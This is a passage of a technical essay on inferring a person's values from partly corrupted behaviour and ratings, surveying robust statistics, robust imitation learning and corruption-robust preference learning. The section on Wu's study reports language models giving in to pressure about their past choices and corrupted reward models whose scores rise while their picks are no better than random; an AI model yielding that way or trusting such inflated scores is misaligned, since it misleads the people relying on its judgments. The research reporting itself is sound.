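One half is also a limit under this definition, but in a different form. If half the evenings in a log mirror the other half, so that every evening of saving has a matching evening out, swapping the labels gives the same log. A method that treats the two options alike must therefore give an answer that stays the same when they are swapped, and the only such answer is that Mara is indifferent. The method can't tell which option she prefers. A method that favours saving from the start would avoid this problem, but it would be wrong about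 anyone who really prefers to go out.

### Pooling Mara's evenings

Suppose that Mara's preference for saving is worth +2 in the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, so that when sober she saves on 88 per cent of evenings. The influence reverses the preference to −2, so that she saves on only 12 per cent of influenced evenings. An assistant that pools all the evenings and applies the formula to the total gets these estimates:

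| Contamination fraction ε | Evenings of saving | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | +2.00 |
| 0.1 | 80% | +1.42 |
| 0.2 | 73% | +0.99 |
| 0.3 | 65% | +0.63 |
| 0.4 | 58% | +0.31 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 42% | −0.31 |

The estimate has the correct sign until half the evenings are influenced, as the symmetry suggests, but its strength falls much earlier. With one influenced evening in five, the estimate is half as strong as Mara's actual preference, and with three in ten it is less than a third as strong. An assistant that uses the estimate of +0.63 will infer that a modest treat is enough to make a night out worthwhile for her.

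The reversal doesn't always come at one half. Let p be the probability that she saves on a sober evening and h the probability that she saves on an influenced one. If h is below one half, the pooled estimate changes sign at

ε* = (p − ½) / (p − h)

Suppose her sober preference is weak, +0.5, so that she saves on 62 per cent of sober evenings, and suppose she always spends when influenced. Then ε* is 0.12/0.62, or about 20 per cent, so the assistant gets her preference backwards even when four evenings in five are free of the influence. With a sober preference of +2 and the same influence, ε* rises to 43 per cent. If the influence is milder, and she saves on 30 per cent of influenced evenings, ε* for that stronger preference is about 66 per cent.

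So the majority rule's second premise, that influenced episodes are a minority, is too weak when each episode contains a single choice, because ordinary slips also count against the person's sober values. The weak saver goes out on 38 per cent of her sober evenings, and the rule counts those evenings against saving along with the influenced ones.

Huber's model gives every observation the same chance of being bad. Hampel calls it too narrow in theory, though he thinks it captures the most important departures from an ideal model. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) generalises it by giving each observation its own probability of corruption. This suits Mara better, since Saturdays are riskier than Tuesdays. If the influence affects 80 per cent of Friday and Saturday evenings and 10 per cent of other evenings, the overall rate is 30 per cent and the pooled estimate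 is +0.63. Dropping Fridays and Saturdays raises the estimate to +1.42. But the assistant would have to know the rates, which requires already knowing which kind of evening to distrust.

### One vote for each evening

The assistant can do better if each evening contains several choices. It can make a separate estimate for each evening and take the median of these estimates, instead of pooling all the choices. A wild evening with forty purchases then counts no more than a quiet evening with two. Median-of-means estimators, which Lecué and Lerasle use to make standard learning algorithms robust, also take the median of separate estimates.

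How well this works depends on how many choices a person makes in an evening. The weak saver always spends when influenced. Assume that her sober choices are separate decisions, each with its own chance of a slip. The median favours saving as long as she mostly chooses to save on more than half of all evenings.

| Choices per evening | Sober evenings that favour saving | Influenced evenings needed to reverse the estimate |
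|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 20% |
| 5 | 72% | 31% |
| 11 | 80% | 38% |
| 25 | 90% | 44% |
| 101 | 99% | just under 50% |

With one choice per evening, the median is the same as a simple count. With many choices, slips within each evening cancel out and the tolerance rises towards one half. This assumes that the choices are separate decisions. If Mara decides at six o'clock whether it will be a cheap evening and every later choice follows from that, 25 choices provide only as much evidence as one.

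The median also preserves the strength of a preference. If Mara's sober value is +2 and her evenings are long, the median stays close to +2 at 30 per cent contamination, while pooling gives +0.63. But the median fails suddenly. Davies and Gather describe moving 20 observations, one at a time, about 200 units to the right. The median is still about zero after nine moves, then jumps to about 100 at the tenth. An assistant that tracked only Mara's median would therefore see very little change until the preference flipped, whereas her pooled estimate would fall as the influence spread.

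There is a floor under the error that no method can get below. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider data that arrive in batches of k observations, where a fraction ε of the batches is bad and may be designed to mislead. Their motivating case is a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users, some of them malicious, but an evening of choices is a batch too. They prove that no method can reliably bring the error below

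2η + ε / √(2k)

even with an unlimited number of batches. The error adds up the mistakes about the probability of each option, and η is the amount by which good batches may differ from the distribution one wants to learn. With 30 per cent of evenings influenced and η at zero, the floor is 0.21 for one choice per evening and 0.03 for fifty. More choices per evening lower the floor, while more evenings do not.

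The first term is the difficult one for people. Fleeson's studies suggest that Mara's sober evenings will differ for reasons other than slips. If mood can change her chance of saving by enough to make η 0.1, a floor of 0.2 remains however many choices she makes. Qiao and Valiant also give methods that come within a constant factor of the floor, but they prove this only for contamination below one batch in 900, a limit they say they could relax slightly. Mara's log has far more contamination than that.

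### Scattered evenings and binges

Estimating Mara's values by the week gives each unit more choices, but it can go wrong even when influenced evenings are rare. A week is clean only if all seven evenings are. If the influence is at work on 10 per cent of evenings, at random, the probability of a clean week is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, so most weeks contain some contamination. If the same share of evenings comes in one continuous binge, far more weeks are clean. In a log of 100 weeks, the binge would last 70 evenings and contaminate ten weeks, or eleven if it started midweek, leaving about 90 per cent of weeks clean.

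Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, analysed this difference for tables of data, where each row is a case and each column a measurement. In the older models, a row is either wholly good or wholly bad. If each cell is instead bad independently with probability ε, a row of d cells is clean with probability (1 − ε)^d, which falls quickly as rows get longer. In an example from Hubert and colleagues, 5 per cent bad cells contaminate 51 per cent of rows with 14 cells and 97 per cent of rows with 70. By the same formula, fewer than half of weeks are clean once scattered influence affects more than about 9.4 per cent of evenings. For 30-day months, the threshold is about 2.3 per cent.

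A week that includes some influenced behaviour can still give a correct estimate. If each evening counts equally, one influenced evening out of seven has a limited effect. But if the weekly estimate is based on money, one night at a casino can outweigh six evenings at home, and a median over weeks may then fail even when nine in ten evenings are free of the influence.

Alqallaf and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation. They generated 20 observations of two variables centred on zero, then gave each value a 30 per cent chance of being replaced with one near 10. The medians of the two variables were still tolerable, at 0.22 and 0.95. They then formed two weighted sums of the variables. Only about 49 per cent of the values of each sum were clean, because both variables had to be clean, and the medians of the sums no longer described the clean data. Taking the medians first and then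 combining them avoids this problem, and Hubert and colleagues recommend this order for estimating typical values.

For Mara, this means estimating her values over units of time no longer than the influence lasts, which for wine is again the evening. A ten-week binge is less of a problem than it looks, because it makes up about 10 per cent of the log whether the assistant counts evenings or weeks.

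### Past one half: a list of candidates

Learning is usually considered impossible when more than half the data are bad. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) accept that no single answer can be reliable in this case, but ask whether symmetry is the only obstacle. If half the data point to one answer and half to another, an observer can still report both. They write α for the share of good data (1 − ε) and study two ways to learn something useful when α is small.

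The first is list-decodable learning, an idea from earlier work by Balcan and others. A problem is list-decodable with m answers if an efficient algorithm can return at most m candidates, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error. The list can be short because a serious candidate needs support from a fraction of about α of the data. Candidates that are far apart can't all rely on the same data, so there can be only about 1/α of them. Bad data that resemble the good data do little harm, and bad data that differ sharply form their own clusters, each of which adds one candidate to the list.

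For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of this length contains an answer whose error is at most proportional to

σ · √(log(2/α) / α)

where σ measures the spread of the good data. When at least 51 per cent of the data are good, the list needs only one candidate.

If 60 per cent of Mara's evenings are influenced, α is 0.4 and 1/α is 2.5, so the list would have about two entries. With many choices per evening, these would be a woman who saves, with a value near +2, and a woman who goes out, with a value near −2. This list is of little use, because anyone can write down "she wants to save" and "she wants to go out" without looking at the log, and one of them will be right. The list becomes valuable when many preferences are at stake. Twenty yes-or-no questions about money, food, sleep and company have more than a million possible sets of answers, and cutting these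 to two or three leaves very little to decide.

### A few verified evenings

Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model provides a way to decide. The learner has a large data set, of which an unknown share α is good and the rest arbitrary, and k verified points that are guaranteed to come from the good distribution. For Mara, the verified points would be evenings that somebody knows were free of the influence, based on evidence other than her behaviour on those evenings. The learner uses the large log to produce the candidates and then chooses among them using the verified evenings.

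A few verified points may be enough. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified points proportional to log m, so going from two candidates to 1,024 multiplies the requirement by only ten. A method for one model can also be converted into a method for the other. Given a method that needs k verified points, one can draw groups of k points from the untrusted data, run the method on each group, and collect the results in a list. After drawing a number of groups proportional to (1/α)^k, at least one group is likely to contain only good data.

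Mara needs more verified evenings when the candidates are closer together. Suppose each verified evening supplies one choice. If the candidates are +2 and −2, an estimate based on one evening is wrong 12 per cent of the time. Using the majority of three evenings reduces this to 4 per cent, and the majority of five to 1.4 per cent. If the candidates are +0.5 and −0.5, even the majority of 25 is wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

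The guarantee has to be correct. If Mara is a saver with a value of +2, but the one evening that the assistant believes to be verified was in fact influenced, the assistant will choose the wrong candidate 88 per cent of the time. The majority rule now depends entirely on who certifies an evening and how, which is the problem that the baseline rule tries to solve.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, apply the semi-verified model to preferences. In their setting, many reviewers each answer r yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a total of n. A share α of the reviewers is good, and each good reviewer gets each answer wrong with probability p. The learner also knows the true answers to a few random questions. Nearly all the remaining answers can be recovered if

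α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

There are 2^r possible sets of answers to r questions. Good reviewers alone give the fully correct set with a frequency of at least α(1 − p)^r. When the condition holds, this is more than 1/2^r, the frequency each set would have if all were equally common. The learner can therefore rule out every set with a frequency of 1/2^r or less, whatever the bad reviewers do. When the condition fails, the bad reviewers can choose their answers so that all sets are equally common, and the data then contain no information about which set is correct. If good reviewers make no mistakes and each answers ten questions, the condition holds as long as they make up just over one in 1,024 of all reviewers.

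One of their examples has the same form as Mara's problem. The true answer to every question is yes, but the data show only that any two answers must agree. The data therefore leave two possibilities, all yes or all no, and one verified answer shows which is correct.

The theorem applies to her log if each evening counts as a reviewer that answers a few questions about what she wants, and 40 per cent of evenings are sober. If her preferences are strong and she slips 12 per cent of the time, two questions per evening satisfy the condition. If they are weak and she slips 38 per cent of the time, five are needed. But the number of evenings must grow roughly as n^r, where n is the total number of questions and r is the number answered per evening. For 20 questions, that is about 400 evenings in the first case and 3.2 million, or more than 8,000 years, in the second. Meister and Valiant had market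 research in mind, where companies with millions of customers can collect data on that scale. An assistant that serves one person could do so only by assuming that other people's sober values resemble hers.

Recent work has improved the accuracy of the candidates. Earlier algorithms kept the list short, but its best entry could still be some way off, and the error grew as good data became scarcer. More verified points could not repair this, since they only choose among the candidates on offer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can make the error as small as one wants. For data that follow a standard bell curve in any number of dimensions, they prove that a list of size

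L = exp(C · log²(1/α) / δ²)

contains an answer with an error of at most δ, where C is a constant. They also prove that no method can do this with a list of a smaller order. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which for a person would be the number of separate preferences to estimate.

The number of verified points needed to choose from this list is proportional to log L / δ². If C were 1 and 40 per cent of the data were good, halving the error from 0.5 to 0.25 would lengthen the list from about 29 candidates to about 680,000, but would increase the number of verified points only sixteenfold. The untrusted data are the larger obstacle, because the amount the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. Mara's choices also don't follow a bell curve, so the result suggests what may be possible for her but isn't yet a method her assistant could run.

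## Algorithms for learning from partly corrupted demonstrations and ratings

Several methods for learning from partly corrupted behaviour already run on real data. Some use demonstrations, and others use ratings, in which a person picks the better of two options. The older methods assume that bad data are a minority. Some newer ones don't, but they need somebody to supply other information instead.

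### Robust Behavior Cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to imitate the recorded actions without using a reward function. Training minimises the average of the loss −log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. The loss is small when the policy π makes the recorded action likely, and it has no upper limit. A few absurd actions can therefore dominate the average, just as one night at the casino dominated Mara's mean savings.

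Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, replaced the average with a median of means. Their method, Robust Behavior Cloning, works as follows:

1. Shuffle the recorded pairs and divide them into batches of b pairs each.
2. Take two policies, π and π′, and compute the average loss of each on every batch j, written ℓⱼ(π) and ℓⱼ(π′).
3. Find the batch with the median value of ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′).
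4. Using that batch alone, adjust π to make the difference smaller and π′ to make it larger.
5. Reshuffle and repeat.

These steps approximate the solution to

min over π, max over π′ of median over j of (ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′))

Here π′ is the policy that π is compared against. If π fits the good data badly, some choice of π′ will fit most batches better, and a few corrupted batches won't obscure this because they have little effect on the median. Both policies therefore tend towards the policy that produced the good data.

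Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". They took 60,000 situation-action pairs from agents that performed the tasks well, then replaced up to 20 per cent of the actions with random or extreme values. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly, while the robust version stayed close to expert performance. With 15 per cent of actions corrupted, ordinary cloning still fell short of expert level even when the sample grew from 5,000 pairs to 80,000. The robust method took about two to four times as long to train as ordinary cloning on clean data.

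The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. Liu and colleagues state their theorem for any contamination fraction ε below one half, but they also require

b ≤ 1/(3ε)

This condition ensures that corrupted pairs spoil at most a third of the batches, even if each one lands in a different batch. Once ε exceeds one sixth, only b = 1 satisfies the condition, and once it exceeds one third, no batch size does, because a batch must contain at least one pair. At 20 per cent, the highest corruption level in the tests, the theorem covers only batches of a single pair, so there is no averaging before the median is taken.

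The theorem limits the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's to a constant times

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ

where N is the number of recorded pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ sets the permitted chance of failure. The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The second, τ, is the value of the objective when training ends, and it includes a part that grows in proportion to ε however much data there is. The distance runs from 0 to 1. If the constants were all 1, a contamination of 20 per cent would allow a distance of √0.2, or about 0.45, even with unlimited data. The case for using the method at that level therefore rests mainly on the robot tests.

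Mara's log is a harder case than the robots because she repeatedly makes the same yes-or-no choice. With b = 1, the median loss is the loss on whichever kind of evening is more common, so the best policy under the objective always picks the choice she made on those evenings. For the weak saver from the previous section, the method therefore fails at the same point as a simple count. Once the influence affects more than about 20 per cent of her evenings, it returns a policy of always going out.

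### Reweighting and sparse noise

Liu and colleagues compared their method with one by Fumihiro Sasaki and Ryota Yamashina, which trains a policy in rounds and gives each recorded action a weight equal to its probability under the previous round's policy. The new policy minimises the average of

−log π(a|s) · π_old(a|s)

Actions that looked unlikely in one round get less weight in the next. This removes errors if the early policy is roughly right, but Liu and colleagues object that it makes the results worse if outliers have a large weight early on. The method can also discard sincere but unusual choices, since they too look unlikely.

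In a simplified version of Mara's log, an early mistake grows with each round. Suppose she is under the influence on most Saturdays and goes out on two Saturdays in three. The first round, with equal weights, gives going out a probability of 67 per cent. If each later round fits the weighted data exactly, it doubles the odds, so the probability rises to 80, 89 and then 94 per cent without any new evidence.

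In the robot tests, Robust Behavior Cloning did better than reweighting. However, those tests corrupted actions at random, so bad actions were unlikely to form a majority in any one kind of situation, whereas they are the majority on Mara's Saturdays.

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) uses a version of this idea, giving each recorded action a hidden variable for its reliability. The method initially assumes that these variables follow a Laplace distribution, whose sharp peak and long tails suit a record with many ordinary actions and a few very unreliable ones. The algorithm alternates between estimating which actions are unreliable, given the current reward function, and re-estimating the reward function with those actions discounted. It learned more accurately than earlier methods on artificial data and real vehicle routes.

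This approach assumes that noise is sparse. That is true of a driver who occasionally takes a wrong turn, but not of one whose employer requires a daily detour past a particular petrol station, because the detour is as regular as anything else in the record.

### Declared limits in place of a majority

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which somebody specifies, for each demonstrator, an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. It does not require most demonstrations to be good, or any demonstrator to behave optimally.

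In one test, 20 demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, but each knew only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so zero would be perfect. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. It stayed at about 0.55 for a standard method that fits rewards to the pooled behaviour, because most demonstrators ignored most shortcuts.

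The limits alone can decide whether Mara's behaviour is taken to favour saving or going out. We can treat her evenings without wine as one demonstrator, who saves 90 per cent of the time, and her evenings with wine as another, who saves 10 per cent of the time. Let d be the value of saving minus the value of going out, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the evenings without wine may fall short by at most 0.1 and the evenings with wine by at most 0.9, d lies between −0.11 and 1, which mostly favours saving. If the limits are swapped, d lies between −1 and 0.11, which mostly favours going out.

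When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That works for a robot with a known task, but for Mara, somebody would first have to know what counts as good performance.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a neural network on behaviour paired with the rewards it was meant to indicate. The network then infers rewards from new behaviour, which can be extremely poor provided it is informative. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples and that somebody knew the true rewards for those examples. Researchers can meet the second assumption for a robot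 by choosing its goal and recording it, but they have no such record for Mara.

### Discounting suspicious ratings

Developers of language models collect ratings in which people compare two answers to the same request. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on these ratings, makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. Sometimes the recorded preference is the wrong way round, which researchers call a label flip.

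Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, proved that none of the existing versions they examined removes the effect of extreme flips. In their alternative, Hölder-DPO, the pull of each comparison on the model includes the factor

σ^γ

where σ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference and γ is a setting, 2 by default. A comparison with a probability of 88 per cent gets a factor of 0.78, and one with a probability of 12 per cent gets 0.014. The more a label conflicts with what the model has learned, the less effect it has.

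Fujisawa and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pairs of film-review texts, flipping up to 40 per cent of the labels at random. Their method beat the alternatives at every level. It estimated the share of flipped labels accurately up to 20 per cent, but when 40 per cent were flipped it estimated only 24 per cent. About 93 per cent of the labels it identified as flipped at the 40 per cent level really were. In a widely used set of ratings from the AI company Anthropic, it estimated that about 25 per cent were noise, and removing the suspicious ratings improved the results of every training method they tried.

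The theory assumes that ε is below one half and that flipped labels are nearly impossible under the correct model. The second assumption, called tail contamination, fails for close calls. If Mara's preference for saving is only +0.5, she goes out on 38 per cent of sober evenings, so a night out is weak evidence of an influence. Comparisons can also look suspicious when raters had no clear standard. In Anthropic's data, many of the suspicious comparisons involved harmful requests where both answers supplied information, and it is not obvious which answer a rater should have preferred.

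For a single choice repeated many times, the training formula amounts to the majority rule. With γ at 2, its value is lowest when the model gives the more common label a probability of 1, however small the majority. If Mara stays in on 51 evenings and goes out on 49, the value is lowest when the model gives a probability of 1 to her preferring to stay in.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) assumes no particular pattern of noise. The method uses each comparison to rule out robot policies that disagree with it, but does so conservatively to limit the damage from wrong labels. The robots still performed well when 30 per cent of labels were corrupted. The method does assume that one correct policy exists and that every correct label agrees with it, which is close to the majority rule's premise of a single stable set of values.

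A method also needs enough good data covering the relevant behaviour. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study ratings for several interacting agents, where an attacker may alter any share ε below one half. If the good data cover every relevant kind of behaviour, the error grows almost in proportion to ε. With narrower coverage, their bound on the error grows with √ε, which is five times as large as ε at 4 per cent contamination. An influence can reduce coverage as well as corrupt data. If Mara enters a casino only after drinking wine, her log contains no sober behaviour in casinos for any method to recover.

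### A budget of false labels

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume a limited number of false labels. Their learner acts for K episodes and receives one comparison after each, and an adversary may flip at most C of the labels in total. The learner tries to maximise its average result in the worst fraction α of cases. Its regret is the total amount by which it falls short of the best policy, and Ni and Lai show that this grows no faster than roughly

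(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d·C/(κ·α)

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ reflects how strongly labels respond to differences in value. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels. It grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per episode falls over time. The second term is the cost of the false labels.

To limit that harm, the learner gives less weight to comparisons about matters on which it has little information, where one false label could distort its estimates most. It sets the weight before seeing the label, so the adversary can't use the label to raise it. In simulations with 6,000 episodes and 20 flipped labels, this roughly halved regret compared with a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally. The result held for four kinds of attack, including one that promoted a misleading target. A method that ignored corruption sometimes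 had even lower regret, but in one setting with 80 flips its range of plausible rewards excluded the true one at some point in every trial.

The learner must be given a valid upper limit on the budget C, which replaces the assumption that most data are good. Twenty labels out of 6,000 is only a third of 1 per cent, but if an influence affects 30 per cent of Mara's evenings, C is 0.3K and the second term grows as fast as K. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the assistant's average shortfall will shrink, however many evenings it observes.

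### Choice blindness and weakened reward models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when a record gets their choices wrong. The test used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen. In the original choice blindness experiment, which used pictures of faces, people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time.

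Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer the person had chosen and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by reference to Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

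That person's reasons came from the swapped answer, but this happened in only 21 per cent of cases. In 34.5 per cent, the reasons matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5 per cent they were too vague to trace. Many participants therefore seem to have retained something of their original choice without objecting. The page also showed only one answer at a time, which made swaps harder to spot.

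The result suggests that asking people to confirm a record is a weak check. If Mara's assistant misfiled an evening and asked her to explain it, a fluent explanation would be poor evidence that the log was right, though she would probably remember a night out better than a paragraph of AI text. The result does not mean that 91 per cent of ratings are wrong, since an ordinary rating system would have stored the original click.

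Using language models as raters does not reliably solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 older models that they had preferred an answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. Removing one model's earlier reasoning from the conversation raised its rate from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When Wu instead urged models to reconsider a choice, the 13 models with a valid test gave in at a median rate of 91 per cent.

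Wu then measured how false labels affect a reward model, a program that learns from ratings to score answers. Wu trained models on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's set, with between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels flipped at random. Wu measured the strength of the signal as the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in separate test data. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gap halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were flipped, while a model with 2 billion parameters reached that point at 32.6 per cent.

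Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, fell only slightly. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent flipped. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can change little even as the gap between the scores shrinks. The pooled estimate of Mara's preference likewise became much weaker long before it changed sign.

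Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests, used the reward models to pick the best, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels were flipped, the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted model's scores for its own picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so anyone who relied on those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

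Corrupting the labels on close calls did the most damage. When Wu flipped the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest gaps in scores, the signal almost disappeared, and the smaller model ranked 40 per cent of test pairs the opposite way from a model trained on the original labels. When Wu flipped the 30 per cent with the largest gaps, the signal stayed largely intact, and the smaller model reversed 23 per cent of pairs. Wu argues that this is because close calls contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. They may also be the easiest to corrupt, since the language models in the earlier test accepted a false account of their choice more often when their preference was weak.

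Wu concludes that structured errors do far more damage than random ones. The experiment supports this for errors on close calls, but flipping only the clear cases also produced structured errors, and these did much less harm.

### Influences that push one way

The corrupted actions in Liu and colleagues' tests had no connection to what the robot was doing. No sensible policy would produce them, so they stand out against good actions in similar situations. Mara's choices after drinking wine, by contrast, follow a pattern. A model on which she loves going out can predict them as well as a model on which she loves saving predicts her sober choices.

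The difference appears even in a simple pooled estimate. Suppose again that her sober preference for saving is +2. One influence makes her decide by tossing a coin, and another reverses her preference to −2.

| Influenced evenings | Estimate if she tosses a coin | Estimate if her preference reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.42 | +0.99 |
| 40% | +0.99 | +0.31 |
| 60% | +0.63 | −0.31 |
| 80% | +0.31 | −0.99 |

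Choosing by coin flip on some evenings weakens the estimate of her preference but never reverses it while any sober evenings remain. An influence that reverses her preference on 20 per cent of evenings weakens the estimate as much as the coin does on 40 per cent, and it reverses the estimate once it affects more than half of evenings.

Label flips are a harder test than random actions because the flipped labels express a coherent set of values, the exact opposite of the rater's. But when researchers flip randomly chosen labels, correct labels tend to remain the majority on every subject until half of all labels are flipped. Real influences are usually concentrated on particular subjects, so they can corrupt most labels on those subjects even when most labels overall are correct.

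Suppose Mara's log covers ten subjects with 100 choices each, and a betting app reverses her preference in 90 of the 100 choices about gambling. Only 9 per cent of the log is contaminated, well within the levels these methods handled in tests. Yet a separate estimate for gambling is about −1.4 instead of +2. A method that discounts improbable choices could then treat her few sober refusals to gamble as the errors. Liu and colleagues' guarantee would not rule this out, because it limits the error averaged over all situations, and a policy that is wrong only about gambling has a small average error.

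An assistant could do better by assuming that Mara's thrift in other matters extends to gambling, which would make her 80 or so bets look suspicious. That assumption is reasonable for many people, but some careful savers sincerely enjoy a bet.

The assistant can at least check whether the choices it has discounted follow a pattern, by fitting a second model to some of them and testing how well it predicts the rest. The second model will do no better than chance if the choices are random errors, and may predict very well if a steady influence caused them. List-decodable learning would report both models as candidates. But a good fit shows only that the discounted choices are consistent with one another, and Mara's sober choices would also pass this test if the assistant had discounted those instead.

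## The rule that a chosen baseline state shows what a person values

Mara's log can contain two patterns of behaviour, each internally consistent, but no indication of which one is sober. The baseline rule settles this from outside the log. Someone designates a baseline state, and only what Mara does in that state counts as evidence of her values.

To state the rule exactly, let bᵢ be 1 if episode i took place in the designated state and 0 if it did not. A set of values V is then the person's own if

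(sum of bᵢ over the episodes where vᵢ = V) > ½ · (sum of bᵢ over all episodes)

This is the majority rule with all the weight on one state. The assistant still has to count, because people slip in any state, but nothing that happens elsewhere affects the result. The argument for the rule has five premises:

- **B1.** The assistant can recognise the state without already knowing the person's values.
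- **B2.** The state is free of the influence.
- **B3.** What the person values in that state has authority over what they value elsewhere.
- **B4.** The person makes enough relevant choices in that state.
- **B5.** The state stays put, so that it means the same at the end of the log as at the start.

B1 lets the assistant sort the log. Given B2 and B4, the majority of the sorted evenings shows Mara's sober values, and B5 lets the assistant rely on that answer later. B3 is a different kind of premise, because someone could agree that Mara values saving when she hasn't drunk wine and still ask why that should decide what happens on the evenings when she has.

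### What the rule gains and what it costs

The majority rule fails once half of the episodes are affected, because the data alone don't show which episodes are sober. Choosing a baseline state supplies that information, so the sober episodes can be a minority. If wine affects 90 of Mara's 100 evenings, the other ten are enough to reveal a strong preference for saving. Those ten evenings serve the same purpose as the verified points in Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model.

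However, a single wrong choice of baseline is enough to mislead the assistant. If guilt keeps Mara at home, an assistant that treats her evenings without wine as the baseline will conclude that she wants to save, and a longer log will only make it more confident.

"An evening without wine" satisfies B1 because an observer can check it with a breath test. To identify "an evening when Mara was herself", the observer would first have to know her values, so that description fails B1. Descriptions such as "when she was thinking clearly" are also risky, because an observer who believes she is a saver will tend to regard her thrifty evenings as the clear-headed ones. Bernheim warns of the same circularity in economics, where researchers identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

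B2 requires more than the absence of wine, because a heavy drinker may be in withdrawal rather than sober on the first evening without it. B5 fails if the state changes but its name stays the same, for example if the assistant's advice has gradually altered what Mara does on quiet evenings.

### How many baseline choices are enough

Let p be the probability that Mara saves on a baseline evening. For a majority count to point the right way 95 per cent of the time, the number of baseline choices must be roughly

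n ≈ 2.71 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

If her preference for saving is weak, at +0.5, then p is about 0.62 and the approximate formula gives 42 choices. An exact calculation gives about 45. If her preference is strong, at +2, three choices are enough.

Ordinary choices probably lie between these cases. According to Sugden's *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), people who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about 25 per cent of the time. If the two answers are independent and all choices are equally close, people pick their preferred option about 85 per cent of the time, and five baseline choices would be enough. By comparison, the weak saver would change her answer 47 per cent of the time.

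Collecting 45 baseline evenings takes about six weeks if nearly every evening qualifies, but 15 months if only one in ten does. Those evenings also have to include the relevant choices. She enters casinos only after drinking, so her quiet evenings at home include none of the choices she faces there.

A few mislabelled evenings make the task much harder. Suppose the weak saver was influenced on one baseline evening in ten, perhaps because she paid for the wine in cash, and she always spends on those evenings. Then p falls from 0.62 to 0.56, and the number of choices needed rises to more than 180. If the share is one in five, which is the limit already found for her whole log, more data will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

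### Choices under different conditions

Economists have developed the most detailed version of the baseline rule. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is an "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person treats as irrelevant, such as the time of the choice or which option is the default.

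Bernheim and Rangel separate ancillary conditions from features of the options by asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. A condition that describes the chooser does not carry over to somebody else, so it is ancillary. This test helps distinguish Mara's Sunday orange from her night out after wine, which the log alone was not enough to do. If the assistant chose her fruit, she would still be bored with apples, so her boredom belongs to the option. If the assistant chose her evening, the chooser would not have drunk a bottle of wine, but the wine would still change what an evening out is like for her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places.

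They then define a relation, P*, of unambiguous choice:

x P* y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is also available

P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked home above dinner, dinner above the casino and the casino above home. Offered all three, Mara could not choose any of them, because an option ranked above it would always be available. This contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that people choose something from every menu. They also prove that P* ranks more pairs of options than any other relation that never overrules a choice.

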